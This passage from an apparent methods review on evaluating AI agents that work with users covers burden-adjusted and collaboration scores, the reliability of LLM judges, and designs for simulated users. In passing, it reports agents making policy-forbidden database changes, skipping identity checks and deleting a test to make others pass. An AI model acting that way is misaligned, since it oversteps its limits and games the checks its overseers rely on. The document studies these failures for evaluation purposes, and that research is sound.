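For SWE-WhatIf, Kim and colleagues combine success and effort into a "burden-adjusted success":

score = s × (n_real + 1) ÷ (n_sim + 1).

Here s is the share of goals the agent met, n_real is the number of messages the original user sent after the opening request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent. The agent loses points if the simulated user has to send more messages than the original user did, and gains points if fewer are needed.

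Suppose the original user sent five messages after the opening. In session A the agent meets 90% of the goals after eight messages, and in session B it meets 70% after three:

A: 0.90 × 6 ÷ 9 = 0.60

B: 0.70 × 6 ÷ 4 = 1.05

Session B scores much higher than session A, although it leaves three times as many goals unmet. Changing n_real wouldn't change the order, because it multiplies both scores by the same amount. The order depends only on success per message (counting the opening request), which is 0.10 for A and 0.175 for B.

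A score per message can favour work that stops early. The table adds two more sessions on the same task.

| Session | Goals met | Messages after the opening | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8 | 0.60 |
| B | 70% | 3 | 1.05 |
| C | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |
| D | 20% | 0 | 1.20 |

Session C meets every goal with the same number of messages as the original, but it scores lower than session D, which leaves most of the work undone. A fourth message in session B would raise the score only if it brought success above 87.5%. The simulated user normally continues while any goals are unmet, which makes a result like D less likely but doesn't rule it out.

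A score of 1.05 doesn't mean that the agent met 105% of the goals, because the score also depends on the number of messages the user sent. An agent could score 1 by meeting all the goals with the original number of messages, or by meeting half the goals with half the messages (counting the opening request). The score has no fixed upper limit. If the original user sent 26 follow-up messages and a new agent did everything from the opening request alone, it would score 27. In a set of 58 tasks, that result would raise the average by about 0.45 compared with a score of 1 on the same task.

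Averages of such ratios can be hard to interpret. On the 35 tasks where no request depended on events during the work, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both met 71.9% of the goals, using an average of 5.6 and 5.5 messages. Their published scores, multiplied by 100, were 79.4 and 86.3. These goal and message averages are almost identical, so the gap in scores must come from how the messages were spread across tasks.

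The ratio also explains much of why Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from fourth on those tasks to first on the 23 tasks with event-dependent requests. Its score rose from 70.6 to 89.2, even though it met fewer goals (55.1% instead of 71.6%) and needed about the same number of messages. On goals alone, it ranked third on the first set and second on the other, within half a point of the leader both times. GPT-6 Sol's fall is more convincing because it also dropped from joint first to fourth on goals. Capping the ratio at 1, or publishing the median alongside the mean, would make it easier to see when a few tasks are responsible for a result.

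Kim and colleagues acknowledge that counting messages only approximates the effort of reading and writing. Suppose that in session A the user sends eight messages averaging 10 words, and the agent's eight replies average 100. In session B, the user sends three messages averaging 200 words, and the three replies average 2,000. Imai and colleagues' formula, applied to words instead of tokens, gives A an effort score of 480 (80 + 0.5 × 800) and B a score of 3,600 (600 + 0.5 × 6,000). B took fewer than half as many messages but more than seven times the effort by this measure. Neither count includes time spent running the program, comparing figures with a source or repairing the deliverable by hand. In law or accounting, where checking is much of the job, this work may take the most effort.

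### Multiplying success by collaboration

In RealCLI, Liu and colleagues multiply the task success rate R by the collaboration score S:

J = R × S.

S covers how the agent handles risks and revised instructions, how clearly it explains its work, how it recovers from failures and whether it leaves dangerous actions under the user's control. Multiplying the success rate by S prevents a high success rate from making up for poor conduct. In one harness, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 47.5% of tasks but scored only 19.1% for collaboration. The product is 9.1%, whereas a simple average would be 33%.

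Multiplying the success rate by the collaboration score also separates agents with equal success rates. Claude Opus 5 in one harness and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in another both succeeded on 62.4% of tasks. Their collaboration scores were 60.2% and 43.1%, so their joint scores were 37.6% and 26.9%.

S summarises performance across types of situation, so 37.6% is not the share of sessions in which the agent both succeeded and behaved well. In the Claude Code harness, 46.8% of runs with a user succeeded, but 91.0% of those failed at least one applicable collaboration check, so only about 4% of runs had a correct result and no failed check.

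J measures the agent's conduct rather than the user's effort. An agent that explains every risk and asks permission before deleting files may score well while giving its user more to read and answer. Assessing how tiring an agent is to work with therefore requires a separate measure.

### Effort worth having

One objection to all these penalties is that some effort improves the work. When the shop developer asked for a faster export, the agent could have asked whether she meant orders or invoices. Asking saves time on average when the probability of guessing wrong is greater than *q* ÷ *r*, where *q* is the time it takes to answer the question and *r* is the time it takes to fix a wrong guess. If answering takes half a minute and a wrong guess takes ten minutes to fix, the agent should ask whenever that probability is above 5%. Here it was 50%, because there were two exports and the agent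 had no way to tell which one she meant.

This question would change some of the scores but not others. Her reply, "the invoices", would replace her later correction, so the number of messages and the burden-adjusted success would stay the same. User Correction would fall from 3 to 2. Imai and colleagues' cost would probably fall too, because the agent would no longer describe its work on the wrong export.

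Counting messages works badly when the agent asks a question that protects the user but doesn't spare them a later message. Suppose an agent meets 90% of the goals after three user messages, in a task where the original user sent five. If it also asks permission before deleting some files, the user's "yes" is a fourth message, and the score falls from 1.35 to 1.08. An evaluator could avoid this by not counting approvals of risky actions as burden.

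To look for evidence that early questions help, Imai and colleagues compared the quarter of sessions with the highest P to the quarter with the lowest. The agent asked probing questions in 44% of its turns in the best sessions and 27% in the worst, but both groups averaged 1.81 questions per session. The rate was higher in the best sessions because they were shorter, and sessions that take less of the user's effort get a higher P. The same problem affects their finding that probing was more common in the early part of the best sessions. They note that only an experiment could show whether asking earlier improves the outcome.

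Effort can also be worthwhile because the user learns from it. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer describes working more closely with the agent when the code is unfamiliar or the requirements are vague. The agent summarises the code, the developer checks the evidence, and they agree on a plan that the developer can confidently hand over. The developer's better understanding will help with later jobs, but it isn't part of the deliverable. Imai and colleagues give the clearer example of a student, who would spend the least effort in a session that simply supplied the answer. If the aim is learning, the quality score should measure what the student can do alone afterwards.

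*Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what extra effort achieves. An earlier version, *Completion ≠ Collaboration*, defines "collaborative effort scaling" as how an agent's usefulness grows as the user becomes more involved, which gives a curve instead of a single score.

Such a curve could explain sessions A and B. Suppose B's agent reaches 70% after three messages and never improves, while A's agent is at 60% by then but reaches 90% after eight. B's agent is better for a quick draft, and A's is better for anything that has to be nearly complete. Evaluators can draw these curves by saving the deliverable after every user message and marking each version, although this multiplies the marking.

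### When to report two numbers

If one agent produces better work and needs less effort from the user, there is no need to combine the two scores. Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest correctness and the lowest User Correction in the SWE-Together table, so any formula that rewards correctness and penalises User Correction will put it first.

When the two conflict, as in sessions A and B, a single score needs an exchange rate between quality and effort. Let V be the value of meeting every goal, measured in minutes of the user's time, and let each message cost *m* minutes. If value rises in proportion to the goals met, A is better when

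0.9V − 8*m* > 0.7V − 3*m*,

which simplifies to V > 25*m*. At two minutes per message, A is the better session if the complete job is worth more than 50 minutes. If a deliverable with 30% of its goals unmet is useless, as some contracts would be, A can be worth choosing for a much less valuable job.

A team that knows roughly what its jobs are worth can use a single score of this kind. Public benchmark designers can't know this for all their readers, so they should report quality and effort separately. Software that chooses between agents, such as a router that sends each request to one of several models, still needs a single number, but whoever designs that score should also publish both parts and the exchange rate between them.

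Another option is to set a minimum quality and compare the user's effort only among sessions that reach it. A comparison of two agents should use only tasks on which both reached the minimum. Otherwise a weak agent may seem to need little help because it passed only the easy tasks.

### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent's average score also doesn't show how much its results vary between runs. Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run, while another solves the same 55% of tasks on every run. The first has the higher pass@1, at 60% to 55%. But it will solve a task on both of two runs only 36% of the time (0.60²), so the second has the higher pass², at 55% to 36%.

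More generally, if *p* is an agent's chance of passing a particular task and its runs are independent, the expected value of pass² is

(average of *p*)² + variance of *p* across tasks.

If two agents have the same average success rate, the one whose successes are concentrated in particular tasks gets a higher pass². Its users can learn which jobs to give it, while users of the other agent have to check every job.

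The share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in two runs is 2 × pass@1 − pass². In the SWE-Together results, this share is about 68% for GPT-5.5 and 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but GPT-5.5 passed both runs on 48% of tasks and DeepSeek on 29%. The two are nearly equal for someone who can try twice and easily recognise a good result, but GPT-5.5 is a much better choice for someone who leaves an agent to work overnight. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 also solved about the same share at least once (69% and 68%), so nearly all of GLM-5.2's advantage is in consistency.

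Whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 comes second also depends on the metric. They tie on pass@1, but GPT-5.5 leads on pass² by 48% to 46%, and Opus 4.6 leads on stable solves by 58% to 55%. The last two metrics can differ because two runs marked 1.00 and 0.75 average 0.875, which counts as a stable solve but not towards pass², since one run failed. Each lead is only two or three tasks out of 109, so calling this a tie would be fairer.

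Effort can also vary between runs. An average of 1.5 corrections could mean that nearly every session needs one or two, or that three quarters need none and the rest need six. In the second case, the user has to stay alert in every session because they can't know in advance which ones will go wrong. Wu and colleagues' averages don't distinguish these cases, but an evaluator could by also reporting the share of runs that needed more than, say, three corrections.

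## Choosing and checking the judge

Every score in the previous section requires a judge to decide whether the agent met a goal or needed correcting. The judge can be a set of executable tests, a database check, an LLM with a rubric, the user, or an outside expert. These judges use different information, so their verdicts on a session can differ even when each is working as intended.

In the version of the online shop session where the new invoice query bills customers who cancelled their orders, the shop's tests pass because none of them covers cancelled orders. An LLM judge that reads only the transcript would probably pass the session too, since the transcript shows a clear explanation and a satisfied developer. The developer would also rate it highly. An expert who reads the query has the best chance of spotting the fault, but might also give credit for the overnight job, which the developer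 has decided to delete.

| Source | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or database check | Whether the final code or data meets fixed conditions | Conduct during the session, late changes of goal, valid solutions that the test's author didn't foresee |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Many specific goals, including conduct if it has the transcript | Faults behind a confident report, and anything outside the rubric |
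| User's rating | Whether the result was what they wanted, and how tiring it was to get | Faults they haven't noticed |
| Outside expert | Faults that take professional knowledge to see | What the user privately wanted, and what happened outside the record |

User ratings are least reliable where faults are hard to see. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code, yet felt more confident that it was secure.

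### A polite conversation with the wrong outcome

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scores 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench in several ways. In one conversation, the agent cancels a flight reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy doesn't allow it, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The database check fails the session because the reservation should still exist, but the LLM judge passes it.

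When the judge assessed the same conversations twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database check on only 56.2%. A judge can be very consistent and still a poor substitute for the check. Two annotators labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least 10 of these, even when it had the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct sessions.

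A simple rule also caught all 11 without using a language model. It compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent had made one. This would be harder to do in a live service, which usually can't specify whether a change is needed, as the benchmark does. The rule would also pass an agent that changed the wrong reservation. Still, if a team can list the actions that always need permission, a program can check those directly and leave the rest to the judge.

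Database checks can also miss policy violations. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy, even though the database ended up as expected. For example, an agent might skip a required identity check and then make the right change.

### A rubric judge, step by step

For SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues combine tests with an LLM judge. Tests alone can enforce details nobody asked for or miss requirements the user added later, and reading the code alone can miss problems that appear only when it runs.

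1. Before seeing any agent's attempt, the judge writes a rubric for the task, based on the code project and the recorded session. It may look at the code from the original session, but the goals have to describe behaviour, so that a different solution can also meet them.

2. Each goal gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The rubric then stays the same for every agent.

3. For each attempt, the judge inspects the final state of the project and uses the results of running code as evidence.

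4. It decides whether each goal is met, yes or no, and gives its evidence.

5. A program adds up the weights of the goals that were met. It also checks that the judge has covered every goal and that the score follows from the decisions.

The score is therefore

score = Σ (weight of goal × 1 if met, 0 if not),

and a run passes at 0.85 or above. Fixing the rubric first stops the goals from drifting towards whichever solution the judge happens to see.

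The code from the original sessions passes on only about 78% of tasks (73 of 93), partly because some goals concern behaviour during the session, such as finding the cause of a fault before editing, answering a question or explaining a change. A final code change can't show whether these goals were met. They make up roughly 35% of the goals that the original code failed to meet.

Suppose the rubric for the online shop gives 0.5 to a faster invoice export, 0.3 to an overnight job that uses the existing scheduler, and 0.2 to explaining how the query treats cancelled orders. Perfect code without the explanation would score 0.80 and fail. The other shortfalls came from incomplete extraction and from real faults, such as one session's failure to fix the main bug despite fixes to several parts of the code. The original code was also written with agents' help, so 78% doesn't measure what people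 achieve alone.

Wu and colleagues point out that the same rubric penalises every agent in the same way, so comparisons between agents are fairer than the absolute pass rates. But an agent that did explain its change gets no credit for the explanation. A designer can avoid this by giving the judge both the deliverable and the transcript, and noting beside each goal which one the evidence should come from.

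### Specific questions and overall impressions

LLM judges agree well with people when the questions are specific. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge and a human disagreed on about 3.5% of 941 rubric decisions, barely more than the 3.3% disagreement between two runs of the judge. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which gave its judge a list of subgoals for each task, reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, though these figures are somewhat inflated because ambiguous cases were counted as agreement.

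Overall impressions are harder to score consistently. When two people rated the success of 90 SWE-chat sessions from 0 to 100, their intraclass correlation was only 0.50. This measure reaches 1 when raters give identical scores, and it falls if one is consistently harsher. Their rank correlation was 0.76, so they agreed much more on how the sessions ranked than on the scores themselves. The best LLM judge reached an intraclass correlation of 0.60 with the combined human ratings. Because an average of two ratings contains less noise than one, the higher figure doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than either person.

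Small disagreements about goals can also add up. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge and humans agreed on 99.3% of individual criteria but only 91.7% of whole runs in one set. If each run had 12 criteria and disagreements were independent, 99.3% agreement on each criterion would produce about 92% agreement on whole runs (0.993^12).

Most of those disagreements were about interpretation. In one case, an agent extracted the wrong data but arranged it in the right structure, and the judge and the human disagreed about whether it had met the criterion for structure. A rubric should therefore specify whether an agent can get credit for a later goal after failing an earlier one.

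Specific questions don't help if they leave out the important faults. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drinks. An LLM judge scored the agent's conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug 125 times. 114 of these notes concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order, and the judge filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. In one scenario, a customer who had just mentioned a dairy allergy asked the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the judge filed its report under brand voice too.

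None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the company's pass-or-fail check ignored the judge's marks and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In another batch of 100 conversations, this check flagged nothing, while human reviewers found 23 defects. Much of the problem was that the check didn't use the judge's observations, although the paper's title suggests that the judge couldn't detect faults.

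### Users against the database check

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Afterwards, the participants said whether the agent had succeeded and rated the experience, including its efficiency and whether they would use the agent again. τ-bench itself checks the database and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

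Participants considered 70.6% of the sessions with a reward of 0 successful, compared with about 67% of those with a reward of 1 (they considered the other 33% failed or only partly successful). The reward was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the customer thought the job was done. Quality ratings were also nearly the same in both groups.

Part of this mismatch is legitimate. The survey let people say that a policy had prevented the agent from completing the task, and 81% of the sessions where they said this had a reward of 1. In such cases the agent was right to refuse but the customer didn't get what they wanted, and a single "success" label can't describe both.

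The participants' verdicts may also be wrong. They were acting out instructions and didn't have the correct final database to compare with, so they could have answered "yes" even when the agent wrongly confirmed a change. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench.

When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations that people had rated, it scored the experience far too high. Its average was 1.11 points above people's on a three-option question about how human-like the agent was, and 0.83 points above on a five-option question about using the agent again. But it rated task success slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would make its task-success ratings worse.

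The gap may be even larger than these figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove sessions with poor role-playing or careless survey answers. One criterion was whether the answers reflected the conversation. In a check on 51 sessions, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered good. Some of the sessions it removed may have contained honest opinions that a language model would not have predicted.

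### Why "satisfied" is usually a good guess

User ratings are scarce, so evaluators may want a model to predict them. The Kolab recordings are one way to test such predictions, because the professionals rated their satisfaction with the collaboration from 1 to 5 for each step of their work. Of 435 ratings, 239 were 5 and 129 were 4, so about 85% were positive. Only 67 were 3 or lower.

The table compares two hypothetical judges on these 435 steps. One always answers "satisfied". The other correctly labels about 80% of the steps rated satisfied and 80% of the rest.

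| Judge | Right on 368 satisfied steps | Right on 67 other steps | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfied" | 368 | 0 | 84.6% | 0 |
| Right about 80% of the time on both | 294 | 54 | 80.0% | 0.44 |

The first judge has the highest overall agreement even though it never looks at the work. It would give every agent the same score and never flag a session worth investigating. Its kappa is 0, which means it agrees no more often than expected by chance.

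The real models had much the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, predicted an average of 4.83 for steps that professionals had rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the professionals' ratings. GPT-6 Astra had the highest correlation, 0.38, though Hayati and colleagues tested it on fewer steps to save money.

Choosing the judge by average error would have favored Gemini, which was the wrong model. Gemini was off by 0.685 points on average, almost the same as always guessing 5 (0.682), while GPT-6 was off by 0.945. But Gemini was off by only 0.05 points on steps rated 5 and by 3.2 on steps rated 1 or 2. GPT-6 was better at telling good steps from bad ones, which is what an evaluator needs to do.

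The ratings may account for some of the weak correlation. More than half are tied at 5, and people weigh their experience differently. One architect rated one step 2 for smoothness but 4 overall. Asking other people to predict the ratings from the same recordings would show how much of the shortfall comes from the models. Until a model predicts the ratings better, it is safer to have the judge decide whether the agent met specific goals and to ask users how satisfied they were.

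### Checking a judge before relying on it

A check of the judge should start with sessions from across the score range. In a random sample of 100 Kolab ratings, only about five would be 1 or 2, too few to tell whether a judge recognises them. To test Claude, Hayati and colleagues kept the steps rated 1 to 4 and sampled 30 of those rated 5. Results from such a sample need reweighting before anyone quotes an overall accuracy. If a judge is right on 90% of good sessions and 50% of bad ones, its accuracy is 70% on a sample with equal numbers of each, but 84% on real traffic where 85% of sessions are good.

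The sample should also include sessions that the judge scored highly. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 SWE-chat sessions with the lowest scores and found that many had ended when the user interrupted the agent before it delivered anything useful. Reading the lowest-scoring sessions is a good way to learn about obvious failures, but it can't reveal failures that the judge scored as successes.

Next, two people should label the sample as they would when testing a codebook, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, as experts did about the severity of failures, they should revise the rubric before working on the judge. It also helps to keep some labelled sessions in reserve to test the chosen judge. Baumann and colleagues tried about ten models and several prompts per task on the same 100 labels, then mostly chose the best performer. The top score in such a comparison is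 usually due partly to luck, so the chosen judge is likely to score lower on new sessions.

Evaluators should then report agreement for each category and each agent, along with the direction of the errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with people on 75 of 80 computer tasks, and in all five errors it failed work that people had passed. Four of the five involved the same agent, whose pass rate was 40.5% when scored by people and 29.7% when scored by the judge. The other agent's rate fell only from 11.6% to 9.3%. The errors therefore narrowed the gap between the two agents from 29 percentage points to 20, which the overall agreement rate of 94% does not show.

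A judge needs a separate test on failed sessions, and planted faults are useful when real failures are rare. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of an artificial support desk. For the types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the request and the reply had the same information for faulty and clean runs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. The figure to report is therefore the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of matching clean runs flagged.

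The same two shares can correct an estimated failure rate. If a judge flags a share *f* of all sessions, a share *d* of real failures and a share *a* of good sessions, the true failure rate is

(*f* − *a*) ÷ (*d* − *a*).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of sessions, catches 40% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good sessions. The true failure rate is then (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.40 − 0.05) = 20%. The correction is impossible when the judge flags failures and good sessions at the same rate, as Mohammadi's first judge did. It also fails for a check that flags nothing, so Zhang, Wang and Lei couldn't use it to correct the ordering agent's rate of zero.

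Finally, evaluators should test whether shortening long transcripts to fit the judge's limits changes its verdicts. Im's judge missed nearly all the forbidden changes even with the full transcripts, so shortening didn't explain those errors. It may matter more in longer sessions, though. A simple test is to run the judge twice on the full text and once on the shortened text. The second full run shows how many verdicts change by chance.

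If shortening changes too many verdicts, the problem may be how the text was cut. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that compresses bulky tool results and removes repetition between steps, while keeping the task, the order of events and any evidence of failure. For a working session, the user's messages should also stay intact. They are usually a small part of the text, and without the developer's second message, a judge could not determine that she meant the invoices.

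## Building a simulated user

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a small patch, and the agent commits its first version before she has read it. She replies, "don't commit yet", and the agent undoes the commit. An evaluator then gives the same task to a new agent, which leaves its patch uncommitted for review. If the evaluator replays the developer's recorded messages, the new agent receives an objection to something it never did. It may apologise, ask what she means or undo good work, and its record will include a correction it didn't need.

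Inventing a user solves that problem, but a language model playing a developer may ask for things that no developer wanted. Kim and colleagues call the aim "faithful adaptability", meaning that the simulated user should react to actions that are not in the recording, but only in ways that the real person's requests and reactions support. The designs below are ordered from least to most closely based on a real person.

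### A model with a goal

In the loosest design, a language model gets a description of what the user wants and writes the user's next message. τ-bench simulates its customers this way. Kim and colleagues' coding baseline does the same, with a description that lists the outcomes the user wanted and when each counts as done. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) adds a role based on behaviour in SWE-chat and limits the number of turns so that a failing agent can't prolong the conversation indefinitely. Its simulated user also sees the reference solution, so it can more easily give the answer away.

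In this design, "commit nothing until I have read it" would be one item on the list. The simulated user would probably mention it near the start, because the goal-prompted baseline tended to state everything in its first few turns. The early warning wouldn't hurt a careful agent, but it would help a hasty one a lot by giving it the rule before it could break it. The evaluation could then no longer distinguish between the two agents.

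### A persona that reveals one requirement at a time

The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* also has the full instructions for the task, but a persona determines when it reveals them. The researchers modelled the persona on the "Expert Nitpicker", the most common type of user in SWE-chat, but had it leave all the coding to the agent. The simulated user opens with a short, vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. Once there is code to look at, it asks for one specific change at a time until the work matches the instructions. If the agent asks about something the instructions don't cover, it replies with something like "your call".

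To make the simulated user's objections specific, the harness shows it the agent's latest changes and lets it search and read the agent's files. The simulated user can't edit the code or run tests.

One task asked for several independent data streams over a single network connection. A neutral simulated user, without the persona, gave the full specification at the start, added one note to the plan and accepted the first version. The user with the persona asked for changes to a constructor, then the configuration, then a set of counters, then the method for opening a stream, and finally asked for a missing method. Across all the tasks, the persona nearly doubled the number of exchanges for four of the five agents. Four of the five also solved fewer tasks with the persona.

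The language model that plays the user also affects the results. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% of the 75 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%, a lead of two tasks for GPT 5.5. With GPT 5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 led by five tasks, solving 30.7% to GPT 5.5's 24.0%. GPT 5.5 was a much more thorough user, inspecting Opus 4.8's work about 90 times per session, compared with about 19 for Opus 4.7. Anyone who publishes a ranking from simulated users should name the model that played them and preferably repeat the evaluation with a second one.

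Slow disclosure also creates a new way for the test to fail, because the simulated user may never state a requirement. About 12% of the labels that the researchers' LLM judge gave to failed runs were for this problem. In one case, the simulated user asked for a function with two arguments, a web address and a list of allowed sites. The hidden tests also called the function with only the address, a case nobody had mentioned.

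The real developer's instruction "Don't commit yet" fits poorly with the benchmark, which tells agents to commit their plan and every revision so that researchers can score each stage. If an agent held back, the simulated user might even tell it to commit, since the persona's instructions include the sample reply "commit the change and send it for review again".

### A script of slices and probes

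In RealCLI, Liu and colleagues keep tighter control by writing a script for each task. Each script has an opening message, about 16 "information slices", six "probes" and a closing message. A slice is a piece of the full specification, which the simulated user provides when the agent asks for it or clearly needs it. A probe sets up a situation that tests the agent's conduct. For example, the user may approve one dangerous command, which tests whether the agent treats that approval as permission for later ones.

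A language model, GLM-5.3, reads the whole script and decides what to send after each of the agent's replies. It may reword a slice but must keep all its content. It must send the core of a probe word for word, and only once. It must not invent requirements, hint at the behaviour the probe tests for, or approve a technical choice that the script doesn't mention. The last rule exists because an agent would reasonably take such approval as the user's decision, and any resulting mistake would be the simulated user's fault.

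A separate judge compares every conversation with its script, and it found no harmful departure in 98.0% of the runs it checked. This is good evidence that the simulated user follows its script, but it doesn't show that real people would behave that way. The designers chose six situations per task partly to cover all the types of conduct they wanted to test, so the scores measure how agents handle risky requests but don't indicate how often agents will meet them.

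The evaluator could write "don't commit yet" as a probe that waits for an early commit. The new agent never commits early, so nothing triggers the probe. The simulated user has instructions not to create work just to trigger it, and the related checks drop out of the score as "not applicable". However, the program that runs the session also keeps the conversation open while any probes remain unsent, which could push the simulated user into sending the message anyway. Someone adapting the design should let the conversation end with untriggered probes unsent. Writing the message as a slice would be worse, because the simulated user has to deliver every slice before the end.

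Scripts are probably the easiest of these designs to use outside programming, because they don't need a recording. A lawyer, for example, could write slices containing the facts of a client's case, and a probe in which the client asks for a backdated letter.

### Recorded messages that wait for their conditions

SWE-Together starts from a particular person's session. For each task, Wu and colleagues work out what the original user wanted and under what conditions each later message would make sense. After every completed turn, the simulated user receives a summary of what the new agent did, its reply and its changes to the code. It also has a memory of earlier turns and of its own decisions. It then takes one of five actions:

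- stay silent
- ask a question
- redirect the agent
- add a requirement
- ask the agent to check something external

Silence is the default. The agent receives a neutral instruction to continue, and the next recorded message stays in reserve.

"Don't commit yet" works well here. The simulated user sends it only if the agent commits early, and the new agent never does, so the message stays unsent. Simulating the user is harder when the new agent makes a mistake that the old one didn't. If the new agent deletes a test to make the others pass, the recording may contain no objection that fits. Kim and colleagues found that in such cases the simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on.

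Wu and colleagues check whether the original requests still come through. Their measure, Intent Coverage, is

0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision,

where recall is how fully the simulated user repeats the original requests and precision is how well it keeps to them. Recall was between 0.71 and 0.74 for all seven agents, so the agents faced similar demands, but more than a quarter of the original content was missing. Some of it should be missing, because a good agent makes some requests unnecessary. The measure can't separate those from requests that the simulated user wrongly left out.

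### Intents, criteria and conditions

For SWE-WhatIf, Kim and colleagues replace the recorded messages with a model of the reasons behind them. An *intent* is something the user wanted, such as a fixed bug or an explanation. Each intent has *criteria*, which describe what would satisfy the user, and *conditions*, which describe what led the user to raise or drop it.

One recorded user asked for a patch to make a command print its help text when someone ran it without the right options. The user also wanted the patch on a new branch and asked for a review of it. The reviewer suggested adding a hint to explain why the help text appears, and the user asked for that too, if the change was small. A simulated user based on this session has four intents, and it asks for the review only after the patch works and for the hint only after a review suggests it.

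During a replay, each intent is blocked, open, raised, dropped or abandoned. An intent is blocked until its conditions are met, open when the user can mention it, and raised once the user has mentioned it. The simulated user repeats three steps after every agent turn.

1. *Assess.* A language model compares the agent's work with the criteria of the raised intents, and checks whether any conditions now hold.

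2. *Update.* Ordinary code changes the states. An intent opens when its conditions hold, for instance. If four turns in a row bring no progress on a raised intent, the simulated user abandons it.

3. *Respond.* A language model chooses what to mention next and writes the message in the original user's style, based on habits such as message length and punctuation.

In one replay of the help-text session, the new agent's first patch printed the help text even when the options were correct. The simulated user asked it to fix that, then requested the review. The new agent had no tool for starting a separate reviewer, which hadn't come up in the recording, so the simulated user asked the agent to review the patch itself. That review didn't suggest a hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay with the same agent, the review suggested a hint, and the simulated user asked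 for it.

Three agents draft, check and revise the intent model. They may require a function name only if the user named it or the agent being tested could find it in the opening request or the starting files. This protects new agents from hidden requirements like get_annotation in SWE-bench Verified. For every condition on raising an intent, the three agents must also ask whether an agent could do everything the user wanted, in a reasonable way, without ever meeting that condition. If doing the work that way would always meet the condition, the condition adds nothing.

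The developer's objection would become a criterion of the patch, that the agent commits nothing until she has read the changes. The new agent meets this criterion, so the simulated user has no reason to object. If the agent later commits too early, the criterion becomes unmet and the simulated user can object. But if the drafting agent made the rule a separate intent with no condition, that intent would be open from the start, and the simulated user might warn the agent before it had done anything, as in the goal-prompted design.

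Kim and colleagues compared four of the designs on 89 tasks, using the same language model for each simulated user. For each kind of error, the table shows the share of replays that had at least one.

| Design | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Failed to step in or stop | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| Persona, from *SWE-INTERACT* | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
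| Conditional messages, from SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| Intent model, from SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

Each design's errors follow from how it works. Simulated users with more freedom speak too soon, while the one limited to recorded messages rarely asks too early but too often lets problems pass. Small differences between the designs mean little, because Kim and colleagues created one of the four, a language model labelled the errors, and their version of the persona couldn't look at the agent's files. Extra requests, usually for something like a diff or another test run, are common in every row, and each adds a message that an evaluation may count as user burden.

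### Trained users and uncooperative users

The designs so far all use models trained to be helpful assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's side of the conversation instead. They took about 384,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each person wanted. They used most of these conversations to train models to write the person's first message from the summary, then each later message from the conversation so far, and finally to end the conversation. Models that are only instructed to act as a user are usually bad at ending conversations.

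The summary has to be vague, because the model repeated it when it contained every detail. Training also worked better when it started from a base model, which hasn't yet learned to be an assistant, than from a finished assistant. Among assistants prompted to act as users, the better assistants made worse simulated users.

With the trained user, GPT-4o's score on maths and coding conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. It may be, but a user who explained the task badly would also lower the score. Their training data would also need to change for agent sessions, because it comes from ordinary chats in passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and a single agent turn with dozens of tool calls can be much longer.

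Other researchers make simulated users difficult. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026), cited by Kim and colleagues, generates user personas to make tests of agents more robust. Some of the designs above include milder versions of such users. The persona in *SWE-INTERACT* won't answer several unrelated questions at once, and in some of RealCLI's probes the user insists on a risky operation or says something false about the files.

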